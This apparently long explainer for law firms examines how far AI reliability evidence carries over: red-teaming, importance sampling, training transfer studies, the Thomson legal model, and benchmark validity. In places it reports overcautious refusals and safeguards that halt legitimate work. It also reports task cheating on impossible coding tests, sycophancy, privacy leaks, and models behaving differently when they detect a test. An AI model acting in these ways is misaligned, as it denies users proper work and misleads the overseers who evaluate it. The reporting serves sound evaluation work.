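Stronger defences can also cause failures. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but could get in the way of harmless users. For GPT-6 Astra, it warned that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface stops. If a safeguard stops a firm's assistant halfway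 through a contract, the task has failed, even if the safeguard worked as OpenAI intended. OpenAI didn't report how often such interruptions happen, so the firm would have to measure that itself.

### Aiming the search at a particular job

Adversarial testing can be used on ordinary tasks as well as dangerous requests. Lawyers could give an assistant conflicting instructions, a precedent full of unusual clauses or a term sheet with a missing date, and record which drafts contain errors. This would probably find more drafting errors per hour than reviewing a random sample of past work, and the firm could then change its instructions or send certain contracts to a person.

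OpenAI already does something similar for factual errors. For the August update, it assembled three sets of prompts: real conversations that relied heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A model with web access checked the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer errors on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets, so its improvement depended on what people asked.

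Part of the gain on the user-reported errors may come from how OpenAI chose them. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same 10%, the second will look far better on a test made up only of the first model's mistakes, even though they are equally accurate. This selection effect can't account for the whole improvement, because Sol did about as well on the two sets that OpenAI hadn't built from reported errors. User-flagged conversations also leave out the errors that users didn't notice, which are the ones a law firm has most reason to fear.

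The 60% is also a relative reduction, measured on prompts that OpenAI selected because models were likely to get them wrong. A firm can't tell from it whether errors in its own work also fell by 60% or, if they did, whether they fell from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%.

### Turning hard cases into an estimate

Hard cases can contribute to an estimate of reliability if the tester corrects for how often they occur in real use. Zhao points to importance sampling, a method that tests failure-prone cases more often than they arise and then gives each result a smaller weight. For n tests, the estimated failure rate is

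(1/n) · Σ F(x) · P(x) / Q(x)

where the sum runs over the tests. As in the earlier formula, F(x) marks a failure on request x and P(x) is the request's frequency in real use. Q(x) is how often the tester chose it.

Suppose 95% of a firm's contracts are routine and 5% are unusual. The firm tests an AI assistant on 100 of each because it expects more trouble with the unusual ones.

| | Routine contracts | Unusual contracts |
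|---|---|---|
| Share of real work | 95% | 5% |
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each result | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Bad drafts | 2 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The raw failure rate is 32 in 200, or 16%. With the weights, it is (2 × 1.9 + 30 × 0.1) / 200, or 3.4%. The raw rate therefore overstates the assistant's failure rate in the firm's ordinary work almost fivefold. But the assistant still gets nearly a third of the unusual contracts wrong, so the firm may want a lawyer to write those.

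The correction works only if the firm knows the real proportions and tests a random sample of contracts from each group. Every kind of request that occurs in real use must also have some chance of appearing in the test. If the firm had tested only unusual contracts, it could not have estimated the failure rate on routine ones by reweighting the results, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 96.5%.

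Most red-team results don't meet these conditions. Testers invent prompts, adapt them after each reply and stop when something works, so nobody knows how likely they were to try a given prompt or how often a real user would send it. Developers could design some of their tests to allow reweighting, but they would have to plan the sampling in advance and use different weights for each customer's work.

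Even with the right weights, a test designed to find faults may give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. In the example, the standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to sampling) is about 1.3 percentage points. Almost all of it comes from the routine contracts, where the estimate is based on two bad drafts. Testing another hundred unusual contracts would reveal more faults but hardly make the estimate more precise. The firm would learn more about how often the assistant will fail by checking more routine contracts, even though most of those drafts will have no faults.

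## Whether training gains carry over to other tasks

Developers choose the cases they use to train and attack their models, and those cases will include few of a law firm's contracts. The third premise in the case for trusting an assistant is that the gains transfer to tasks its training didn't cover. Experimental results on transfer seem to conflict. Some models improved on dozens of tests unlike their training, while others lost more on unfamiliar subjects than they gained on familiar ones.

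### Subjects, behaviours and conditions

Training gains may carry over to other subjects, other behaviours or new conditions of use. For example, a model that learns to check each step of a proof might also check each cross-reference in a lease. A model trained to be helpful might also become more truthful or better at keeping information confidential. An assistant that drafts well from clear instructions might also do so late in a long conversation or when a user pushes for something improper.

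A law firm needs all three kinds of transfer, and evidence of one is only weak evidence of the others. The firm's AI assistant should know how a liability cap works, point out when the client's instructions don't specify one, and still point this out when a hurried partner demands a finished draft.

### From mathematics to law and medicine

In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Hu, Zhu and colleagues at the University of Illinois compared 14 open models with the versions their developers had started from. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and most had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or both. The comparison used 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in coding, and five covering law, medicine, finance and fact-checking.

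Across 14 models, accuracy rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 1.5 points in the others. Only eight of the models improved in their own subjects, and results varied widely. One coding model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, trained on mathematics and code, gained 30 points in those subjects and 46 in the rest. Fino1-8B, a finance model, lost 4 points in finance and 28 in other subjects. Because the results varied so much, the small average loss is weak evidence that training usually harms other skills.

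The developers had used different data and methods, so the researchers ran a more controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same settings, one on mathematics, one on code and one on general reasoning, using 40,000 problems for each. No copy improved by a statistically significant amount outside its own subject, and the mathematics and code copies got significantly worse outside theirs.

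Across the existing models they studied, Hu and colleagues found that gains carried over between mathematics and code, where solutions follow fixed logical steps. Gains in those subjects didn't carry over to law, medicine or finance, which require weighing evidence and dealing with ambiguity. In the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, they say they focused on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so their results don't show how far gains from training on human preferences carry over.

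A second group, led from Carnegie Mellon University, got a more encouraging result. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that did well at mathematics and found that only some had also improved in other areas. A model's training method was a better predictor of this than its size or design. Gains carried over more in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

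To check this, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a text predictor with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In one, the model imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. In the other, it tried the problems itself and received a reward for each right answer.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
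| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine, average of four tests | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Medicine alone (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The paper gives 60.0 instead of 51.0 for the second average after reinforcement learning, but its four scores average 51.0.

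The researchers summarise transfer with an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The model trained by reinforcement learning scored about 80 on the other reasoning tests and 29 on tests that need little reasoning. These scores are based on relative gains, which give a lot of weight to tests with low starting scores. Almost nine-tenths of the gain behind the score of 29 comes from one test of conversational question answering, on which the model went from 10.0 to 28.2. The starting model had never learned to answer users, so part of the apparent transfer may have come from learning to answer questions at all. The model's ability to follow instructions, which matters more for drafting a contract, hardly changed.

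Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. After reinforcement learning, the model's word choices and its internal activity on mathematics stayed closer to the original model's. But on the tests that need little reasoning, internal activity shifted almost equally under both methods (36.9 and 38.2 on their scale) while average scores differed by 32 points, so the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation.

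### From helpfulness to truthfulness and privacy

RLHF usually rewards answers for being good in general, and developers hope that more specific virtues will follow. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju of Harvard tested this in *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) on four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained one copy with a reward model and PPO and another with DPO.

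| Aspect | Test | Change after training | Stage mostly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognise that 983 described actions are wrong | Misses fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO | Both |
| Toxicity | Continue sentences likely to draw offensive text | No clear change | A slight rise, then a fall |
| Stereotypes | Say whether 1,152 biased statements are right | Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% | Imitation |
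| Truthfulness | Choose the true answer on TruthfulQA | Accuracy fell by 25% on average | Imitation |
| Privacy | Withhold details a user gave in confidence | Leaks rose by 12% | PPO and DPO |

Some of the gain in ethics could be due to sycophancy, which Li and colleagues suggest as an explanation for the rise in stereotyping. Every action in the ethics test was wrong, so "yes, this is wrong" was always the right answer, while in the stereotype test "yes" was always a fault. A model that had simply become more agreeable would have improved on the first test and got worse on the second, as these models did.

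The truthfulness result from Li and colleagues at Harvard is the opposite of OpenAI's with InstructGPT, which did far better on TruthfulQA after RLHF. But InstructGPT was much larger and wrote its own answers, whereas the Harvard models chose from a list. OpenAI's contractors also followed different instructions from the people who produced Anthropic's data. Li and colleagues expected larger models to show similar harms, but the improvements in InstructGPT and GPT-4 make this doubtful for truthfulness. The effect of preference training on truthfulness evidently varies, so a buyer who knows only that a developer used RLHF can't tell whether it made the model more or less truthful.

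The privacy result may matter most to a law firm. Training by imitation had little effect on leaks, but PPO and DPO made the models more willing to reveal what a user had asked them to keep secret. The researchers attribute this to people rewarding helpfulness, which teaches a model to comply. The test was artificial, since someone supplied a detail and then asked for it back. Still, it suggests that a more helpful assistant isn't necessarily more discreet.

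### Training for honesty and caution

A developer can instead directly reward the behaviour it wants. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about irreversible harm and fairness. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve fields, from medicine to law. A good answer might have to correct an unsupported medical claim, or separate what a scientist had measured from what they had assumed. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response.

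These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard data made up the rest. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the standard data. The researchers tested both models on 53 evaluations that others had built independently, covering deception, cheating on tasks, safety and health.

The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The model did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used real traffic from OpenAI's products, but the average gain there was only 3.6 points. That is probably a better guide to what ordinary users would notice.

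Two further runs tested transfer between subjects. In the first, the researchers left all health and science conversations out of the 5%, and the model still improved on health evaluations, some of which used criteria written by doctors. In the second, they used only health conversations, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points across the 19, and got significantly worse on one. On a set of impossible coding tasks that test whether a model cheats, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, so it still did badly on most of that test.

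A control run, which is more direct evidence about RLHF, used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. It produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven of them. This result and the Harvard one suggest that developers get honesty by rewarding it directly and can't count on getting it by rewarding helpfulness.

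The training also made the model more cautious, raising its refusal rate from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Refusals don't explain all the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered. But a firm would have to count any refusal of a proper request as a failure, and if most of the everyday requests were proper, such failures nearly doubled from a low base.

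### When someone pushes the model to misbehave

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested both models with an instruction to behave like a bad medical adviser, who is overconfident and leaves out important considerations. On five health and mental health evaluations, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The average score of the model trained on the traits fell from 0.455 to 0.336, a drop less than half as large. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the training hadn't made the model generally harder to direct.

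Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained models to give bad medical advice. A model that had already learned the traits got worse at health but kept most of its good behaviour elsewhere, while a model with no reinforcement learning got worse in all areas. This comparison can't show whether the traits or reinforcement learning in general made the difference. In their summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, they call for more work to separate the two.

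Both experiments involve deliberate pressure towards harm. Resistance to a hostile instruction doesn't show how a model handles the more ordinary ways conditions vary at a law firm, such as a forty-page precedent or a search tool that returns the wrong file.

### How the findings fit together

The four studies trained different models for different things and had different ideas of a distant task.

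| Study | Who ran it | Models | Trained on | Counted as distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | University of Illinois | 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Mostly mathematics and code | Other subjects, including law, medicine and finance |
| Huan and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon and others | 14 billion in the controlled experiment | Mathematics | Science, code, planning, conversation |
| Li and colleagues | Harvard | 1.4 to 7 billion | Helpful and harmless answers | Ethics, toxicity, stereotypes, truthfulness, privacy |
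| Jagadeesh and colleagues | OpenAI | An OpenAI model of undisclosed size | Honesty, caution and similar traits | Other subjects and other forms of misconduct |

The two studies of mathematics mostly measured skill, and their models began with different amounts of training in reasoning. The Illinois team's 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, so it had less to gain from more practice at mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter text predictor had nearly everything to learn. Its gain on medical questions was a modest 2.6 points, which is closer to the Illinois result than the averages suggest.

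OpenAI mainly measured disposition, or how a model tends to behave with the knowledge it has. A habit of admitting uncertainty can apply in any subject because it requires no new facts, whereas a model needs specific knowledge to tell which warranty protects a buyer. The evaluations of deception and cheating also have a lot in common with the trained traits, even when the subject is different. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this as part of their hypothesis that a few underlying tendencies may drive many kinds of good behaviour. Their measurements only partly support that hypothesis. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of 0.107, which is low but more than chance would produce.

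If this reading is right, training for honesty should make an assistant more likely to flag a missing governing law but shouldn't much improve its knowledge of indemnities. But the model trained on the traits also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test and 4.7 points higher on difficult science questions, and the researchers don't explain why. None of the four studies had lawyers check finished contracts. The Illinois team's legal benchmark, LegalBench, tests skills such as spotting issues and applying rules.

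### Training on legal work

A developer that wants a model to be good at law can train it on law instead of relying on gains from other tasks to carry over. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and news, did this in 2026. The company turned Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from China, into Thomson-1.0-Large, a model for legal, tax and news work. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million.

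Training began with a short stage that adjusted the model's values to a publicly written set of principles. The model then learned from more text, from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning. Programs determined some of the rewards by checking, for example, whether citations were valid. Model judges scored the rest, including how well a draft met a rubric for legal documents.

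Three of the tests relate to drafting. The first uses 100 requests from legal experts to draft a document, and the model GLM-5.2 scores each result against a rubric. A separate check catches documents of the wrong type, so a well-written letter scores badly if the request was for a contract. The score is part of a combined result for five sets of expert queries. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests longer legal assignments. ContractScrub tests whether a model can find the errors in 44 contracts, such as undefined terms and wrong cross-references. Nine experienced lawyers marked these errors and planted some of them.

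| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | After the values stage | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert queries, including drafting | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.2 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| ContractScrub | 40.9 | 55.4 | 56.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

The gain on Harvey's benchmark is the best evidence that legal training worked, since it came entirely after the values stage. The gain on ContractScrub is harder to interpret because nearly all of it came before the legal training began. The values stage used about 210 hours of chip time, compared with about 88,000 for the rest, and it probably taught the model little about proofreading contracts. It may have removed some habit that was lowering the original model's scores, which would also explain the jump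 on long documents. At 56.3%, the finished model still missed more than two-fifths of the items it was supposed to find, averaged across the test's nine categories.

Coding performance got worse, and the score on a test of command-line work fell from 54.0% to 48.3%. Chen and colleagues were not trying to improve coding, but they note that agents increasingly depend on it.

The decline in robustness is more worrying for a law firm. The robustness score combines two legal tests. The first tests whether the model identifies which facts are missing from a question, and its score rose from 52.7% to 57.9%. The second tests whether the model declines or explains the problem when a user tells it to draft an argument from a case that a court has since overruled. The combined score fell, so the second score must have fallen, from about 81% to about 63% if the two tests count equally. The model became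 better at legal assignments but more likely to write an argument that it should have questioned. Most of the decline happened in the values stage, and later training reversed only some of it.

Claude Opus 4.8, a general model from Anthropic, scored 86.9% on Harvey's benchmark and 61.7% on ContractScrub, slightly ahead of Thomson on both. A firm therefore can't assume that a model built for lawyers will beat the best general one. These scores don't prove that skill transferred from other subjects, because Opus's training may well have included legal work.

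### What the in-house tests can support

Thomson Reuters has sensible reasons for writing its own tests. Public questions leak into training data, and few public tests involve drafting a document that meets a practitioner's constraints. However, the company's drafting test closely resembles its training, which also rewarded documents that satisfied a rubric, so the test may miss the same errors that the training missed.

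The design of a model judge also has a large effect on how closely it agrees with experts. Chen and colleagues compared several judges with four legal experts on a different task, answering legal questions from supplied sources. A judge that gave one overall mark had a correlation of 0.35 with the experts. Their own method, which checks each claim and each required point separately, reached 0.78. This result supports using their method for research answers but doesn't establish how well GLM-5.2 marks contracts.

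The company also ran a blind comparison in which 35 attorney editors wrote 2,009 legal requests and 1,026 general ones, then compared Thomson's answers with those of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. On the legal requests, they preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival in 26% to 33%. They rated Thomson's answers as more complete and more useful. Average ratings for legal soundness were much closer, with Thomson's between 1.2 points below and 2.4 points above the rival's. Only 6% of the legal requests were for drafting, or about 120 across all five rivals, so the study provides little evidence about contracts.

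Thomson also had access to the company's legal databases in the comparison, while the other systems had to search the web. When the editors compared Thomson with a version that had only the news tools, they preferred the full system on 57% of legal requests and the reduced one on 24%. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the databases and instructions rather than the training. OpenAI also improved legal research without a new model when it built Astra for Law, so a firm choosing between a specialised model and better tools should first try the tools with a general model.

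## Whether general evaluation scores predict performance in a given use

Thomson's scores came mostly from tests of legal work, but a law firm comparing assistants will find many more scores from tests that cover dozens of subjects. The fourth premise in the case for trusting an assistant is that these general scores predict performance on a specific task. They help predict which of two models will do better, especially if one is much newer, but they are a poor guide to how often either will fail at a given task. They predict failure rates even less well when the result also depends on the person using the model.

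### What each score averages over

General evaluations come in four main kinds.

| Kind | Example | What testers record | What the score averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | MedQA, from medical licensing exams | Whether each answer is right | The questions in the set |
| Preference rankings | Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers a visitor prefers | Visitors and whatever they ask |
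| Agent tasks | τ-bench | Whether the agent completes the task | The test's tasks, with one set of tools |
| Composite indexes | Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | Scores from other tests | The tests, by weights the publisher chooses |

None of these averages is based on a particular firm's operational profile. An exam score usually gives every question the same weight, however rarely that kind of problem comes up in practice. An agent test may give the model different tools from those in the product the firm buys.

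A composite index can hide large differences. A model that scores 95% on mathematics and 55% on long documents has the same simple average, 75%, as a model that scores 75% on both. A firm that works from forty-page precedents would probably be better off with the second model.

Preference rankings have no fixed standard of quality. Many use an Elo scale, borrowed from chess, on which a model with a lead of d points should win a share of comparisons equal to

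1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. As with reward model scores, only the differences between ratings matter, so a rating doesn't measure whether either answer was good enough to use.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is how well a test score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They separated each benchmark into an ability, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that turns answers into a score. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

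Suppose someone publishes a test called "contract drafting" that asks models to pick the best of four clauses. A model could score well without being able to write a clause or notice that one is missing. The test would measure an easier task than the one it is named after.

The review found weaknesses in benchmark design that could cause such gaps. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% chose any of their questions by random sampling. About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Of the articles, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

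Bean and colleagues illustrate the sampling problem with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. Legal exam questions could have a similar flaw, since they normally include every relevant fact, while a client's email may not.

A benchmark may still be valid even if its authors offer no evidence that it is. Some of the reviewers' categories also required judgement, and two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also ends in 2024, before several tests based on professional work came out.

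### Leaked questions, wrong answers and recognisable tests

A benchmark with a well-chosen task can still give a misleading score if the model has already seen the answers, a problem called contamination. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *First, do NOHARM*, using a medical benchmark of 1,100 tasks based on real requests from doctors to specialists. They published some cases and kept the rest private. To see what contamination would look like, they gave one model the public cases in its prompt and trained another on them. Both got nearly perfect scores on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed this pattern, and scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.95.

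Contamination can also distort the level of a score while barely affecting the ranking of models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports an example from related work on a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998) but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

Wrong answer keys are another source of error. When Kelly and colleagues at Google built Humanity's First Exam, a test of questions people find easy, they audited 251 families of prompts and discarded 115 for reasons that included ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, grading problems, and variants that changed the task. They don't report how many had wrong reference answers. For the finished test, they had another model check the answers marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% of them, or about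 0.3% of all answers, as possibly correct or defensible.

A few errors in a test's answer key matter most when models score near the top of the scale. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer will score 98%. A less accurate model could score 99% by making some of the same mistakes as the key.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, cites research reporting that language models often detect when they are being evaluated. This should matter more for tests of conduct than for tests of knowledge. Detecting a test can make a model unusually careful with a secret, but it can't supply a legal rule the model hasn't learned. It is still unclear how much detection changes scores on ordinary office work. A firm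 can reduce the risk of detection by testing with real past instructions, including their typos and irrelevant attachments.

### Ceiling and floor

Most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the hardest work it can do, better than its floor, the standard it meets every time. Humanity's First Exam measures both on the same easy questions. The model gets four tries at each of the four prompts in a family. The ceiling is the chance that at least one of the sixteen answers is right, and the floor is the chance that all sixteen are.

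| Model, at its highest tested effort | Right on one try | At least one right in sixteen | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

All five models look almost equally good by the ceiling measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored one point higher than GPT-6 Astra on a single try, but nine points higher when every answer had to be right.

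On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the floor measure came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half came from prompts it sometimes got right. Refusals also lowered some models' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0% if refusals and answers cut off by a length limit had counted as correct.

These scores depend on settings that a buyer might change to save money. GPT-6.2 Astra's floor score fell to 74.3% at low reasoning effort. Its predecessor scored 80.9% at the same setting, although the margins of error overlap. A firm that chose the newer model for its published score and then ran it at the cheaper setting might get no improvement in reliability.

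Scores also depend on the kind of request. Errors in interpreting images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The top nine models had floor scores of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. A firm that works with typed contracts should pay more attention to the text scores, while one that receives scans with handwritten amendments also needs the image scores. Both would still need to test the models on actual contracts.

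People can't reliably find these weak spots by looking for the tasks they find difficult themselves. Across 19 categories of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories. A lawyer who checks only the parts of a draft that a junior colleague would find hard may therefore miss some of the assistant's mistakes.

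### A trial with the public

Humanity's First Exam tests a model on its own, whereas *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people have to get the answer from a model. The University of Oxford trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, involved 1,298 adults in the UK.

Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios about a person with symptoms. They had to choose a level of care, from self-care at home to an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or a trusted website.

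The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models. In a further test, they used GPT-4o to simulate the patient seeking help from one of the three models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

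People with a chatbot did no better at choosing care than people without one, and the group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Some of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Across all the conversations, each model mentioned a relevant condition only about 66% to 73% of the time, well below its rate when it had the whole scenario. People then lost more of the benefit by not using what the model told them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

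The models also responded inconsistently to similar descriptions. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One was advised to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Exam scores did little to predict these problems. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, compared each model's score with the results of the people using it, and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

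Simulated patients didn't predict the human results either. They did better than real people on average and varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's. GPT-4o played every patient, so it probably selected and described symptoms in much the same way each time. Real people left out different facts, asked leading questions, and sometimes ignored good advice.

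*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a related weakness of medical benchmarks, which it calls the preformulation gap. Test cases usually begin after someone has turned a patient's story into an organised description, so they skip a large part of the consultation. Contract tests can have a similar gap, because a benchmark may supply a complete list of agreed terms, whereas a lawyer might forget to tell the assistant that the client wants a liability cap.

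### Evidence from newer models

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, so its percentages are for models more than two years old. Participants also imagined their symptoms rather than experiencing real ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that better design can help users. It tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for a medical appointment by gathering background and suggesting questions for the doctor. Across 866 conversations, both patients and doctors who didn't know which version they were judging rated it significantly better than a chatbot with minimal instructions. Both versions used the same underlying model, so a general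 score for that model could not have predicted the difference. The study doesn't overturn the Oxford result, because every participant used a chatbot and none had to work out unaided whether they needed care.

Doctors also appear to benefit from a more recent model, though not as much as they could. Wu and colleagues had 101 American doctors answer cases with ordinary resources, with GPT-5.4, and with any tool they liked, in random order. The doctors did better when they had access to AI, but they often left out useful recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone.

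The same project found large differences between systems on medical management, even though leading models have reached the top of many medical knowledge tests. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a necessary test. When the researchers typed some of the cases into finished medical products, the results were worse than through the programming interface in every comparison they could make. They ran the two sets of tests at slightly different times, which may explain part of the gap.

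A product aimed at the public also did poorly on urgent cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of this service, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each one in 16 versions. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, although it handled classic ones such as strokes correctly. When a friend or relative played down the symptoms in borderline cases, its advice shifted, usually towards less urgent care. According to the paper on evaluation formats, the format of such a test can contribute to the failures it measures, so the rate in ordinary use may not be 52%.

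### How closely benchmark scores agree

There is also substantial evidence in favour of general scores. Zhu studied results that Artificial Analysis had published by July 6, 2026 for 12 benchmarks. Four represented paid professional work or tasks with tools, and the other eight covered areas such as academic knowledge and following instructions. Across the 96 model configurations with all 12 scores, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The same model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations, but the main results held when Zhu kept only one per model.

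Zhu then tried to predict each professional benchmark from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation between models. A more detailed summary raised this to 81%, so the average captured most of the predictive information in the other scores. Newer models also tended to do better, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores.

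Older research found the same pattern in other sets of models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, summarises two studies with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Those scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so this result is only partly independent of Zhu's.

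Two tests can be weakly correlated even when scores across a group of tests are strongly related overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Yet the correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, was only 0.04. Some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models, so this one may be low by chance.

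General scores are still useful to a firm choosing a model. If one model is far ahead of another on many tests, it will probably also be better at drafting contracts. General scores are less helpful for choosing between the few newest models, because much of the agreement between these scores and performance on specific tasks comes from comparing strong models with weak ones. Rankings can also change on legal work.

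### Why a correlation doesn't give an error rate

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It contains no information about how high either set is. Suppose three models have these general scores and failure rates:

| Model | General score | Bad drafts of a standard confidentiality agreement | Bad drafts of a complex supply contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 3% | 30% |
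| B | 70 | 2% | 20% |
| C | 80 | 1% | 10% |

The general score predicts the models' order perfectly for both kinds of contract, with a correlation of −1. But model C is ten times as likely to produce a bad draft of a supply contract as of a confidentiality agreement. A partner who knew only the scores and correlations could pick the best model but couldn't tell whether to expect one bad draft in a hundred or one in ten.

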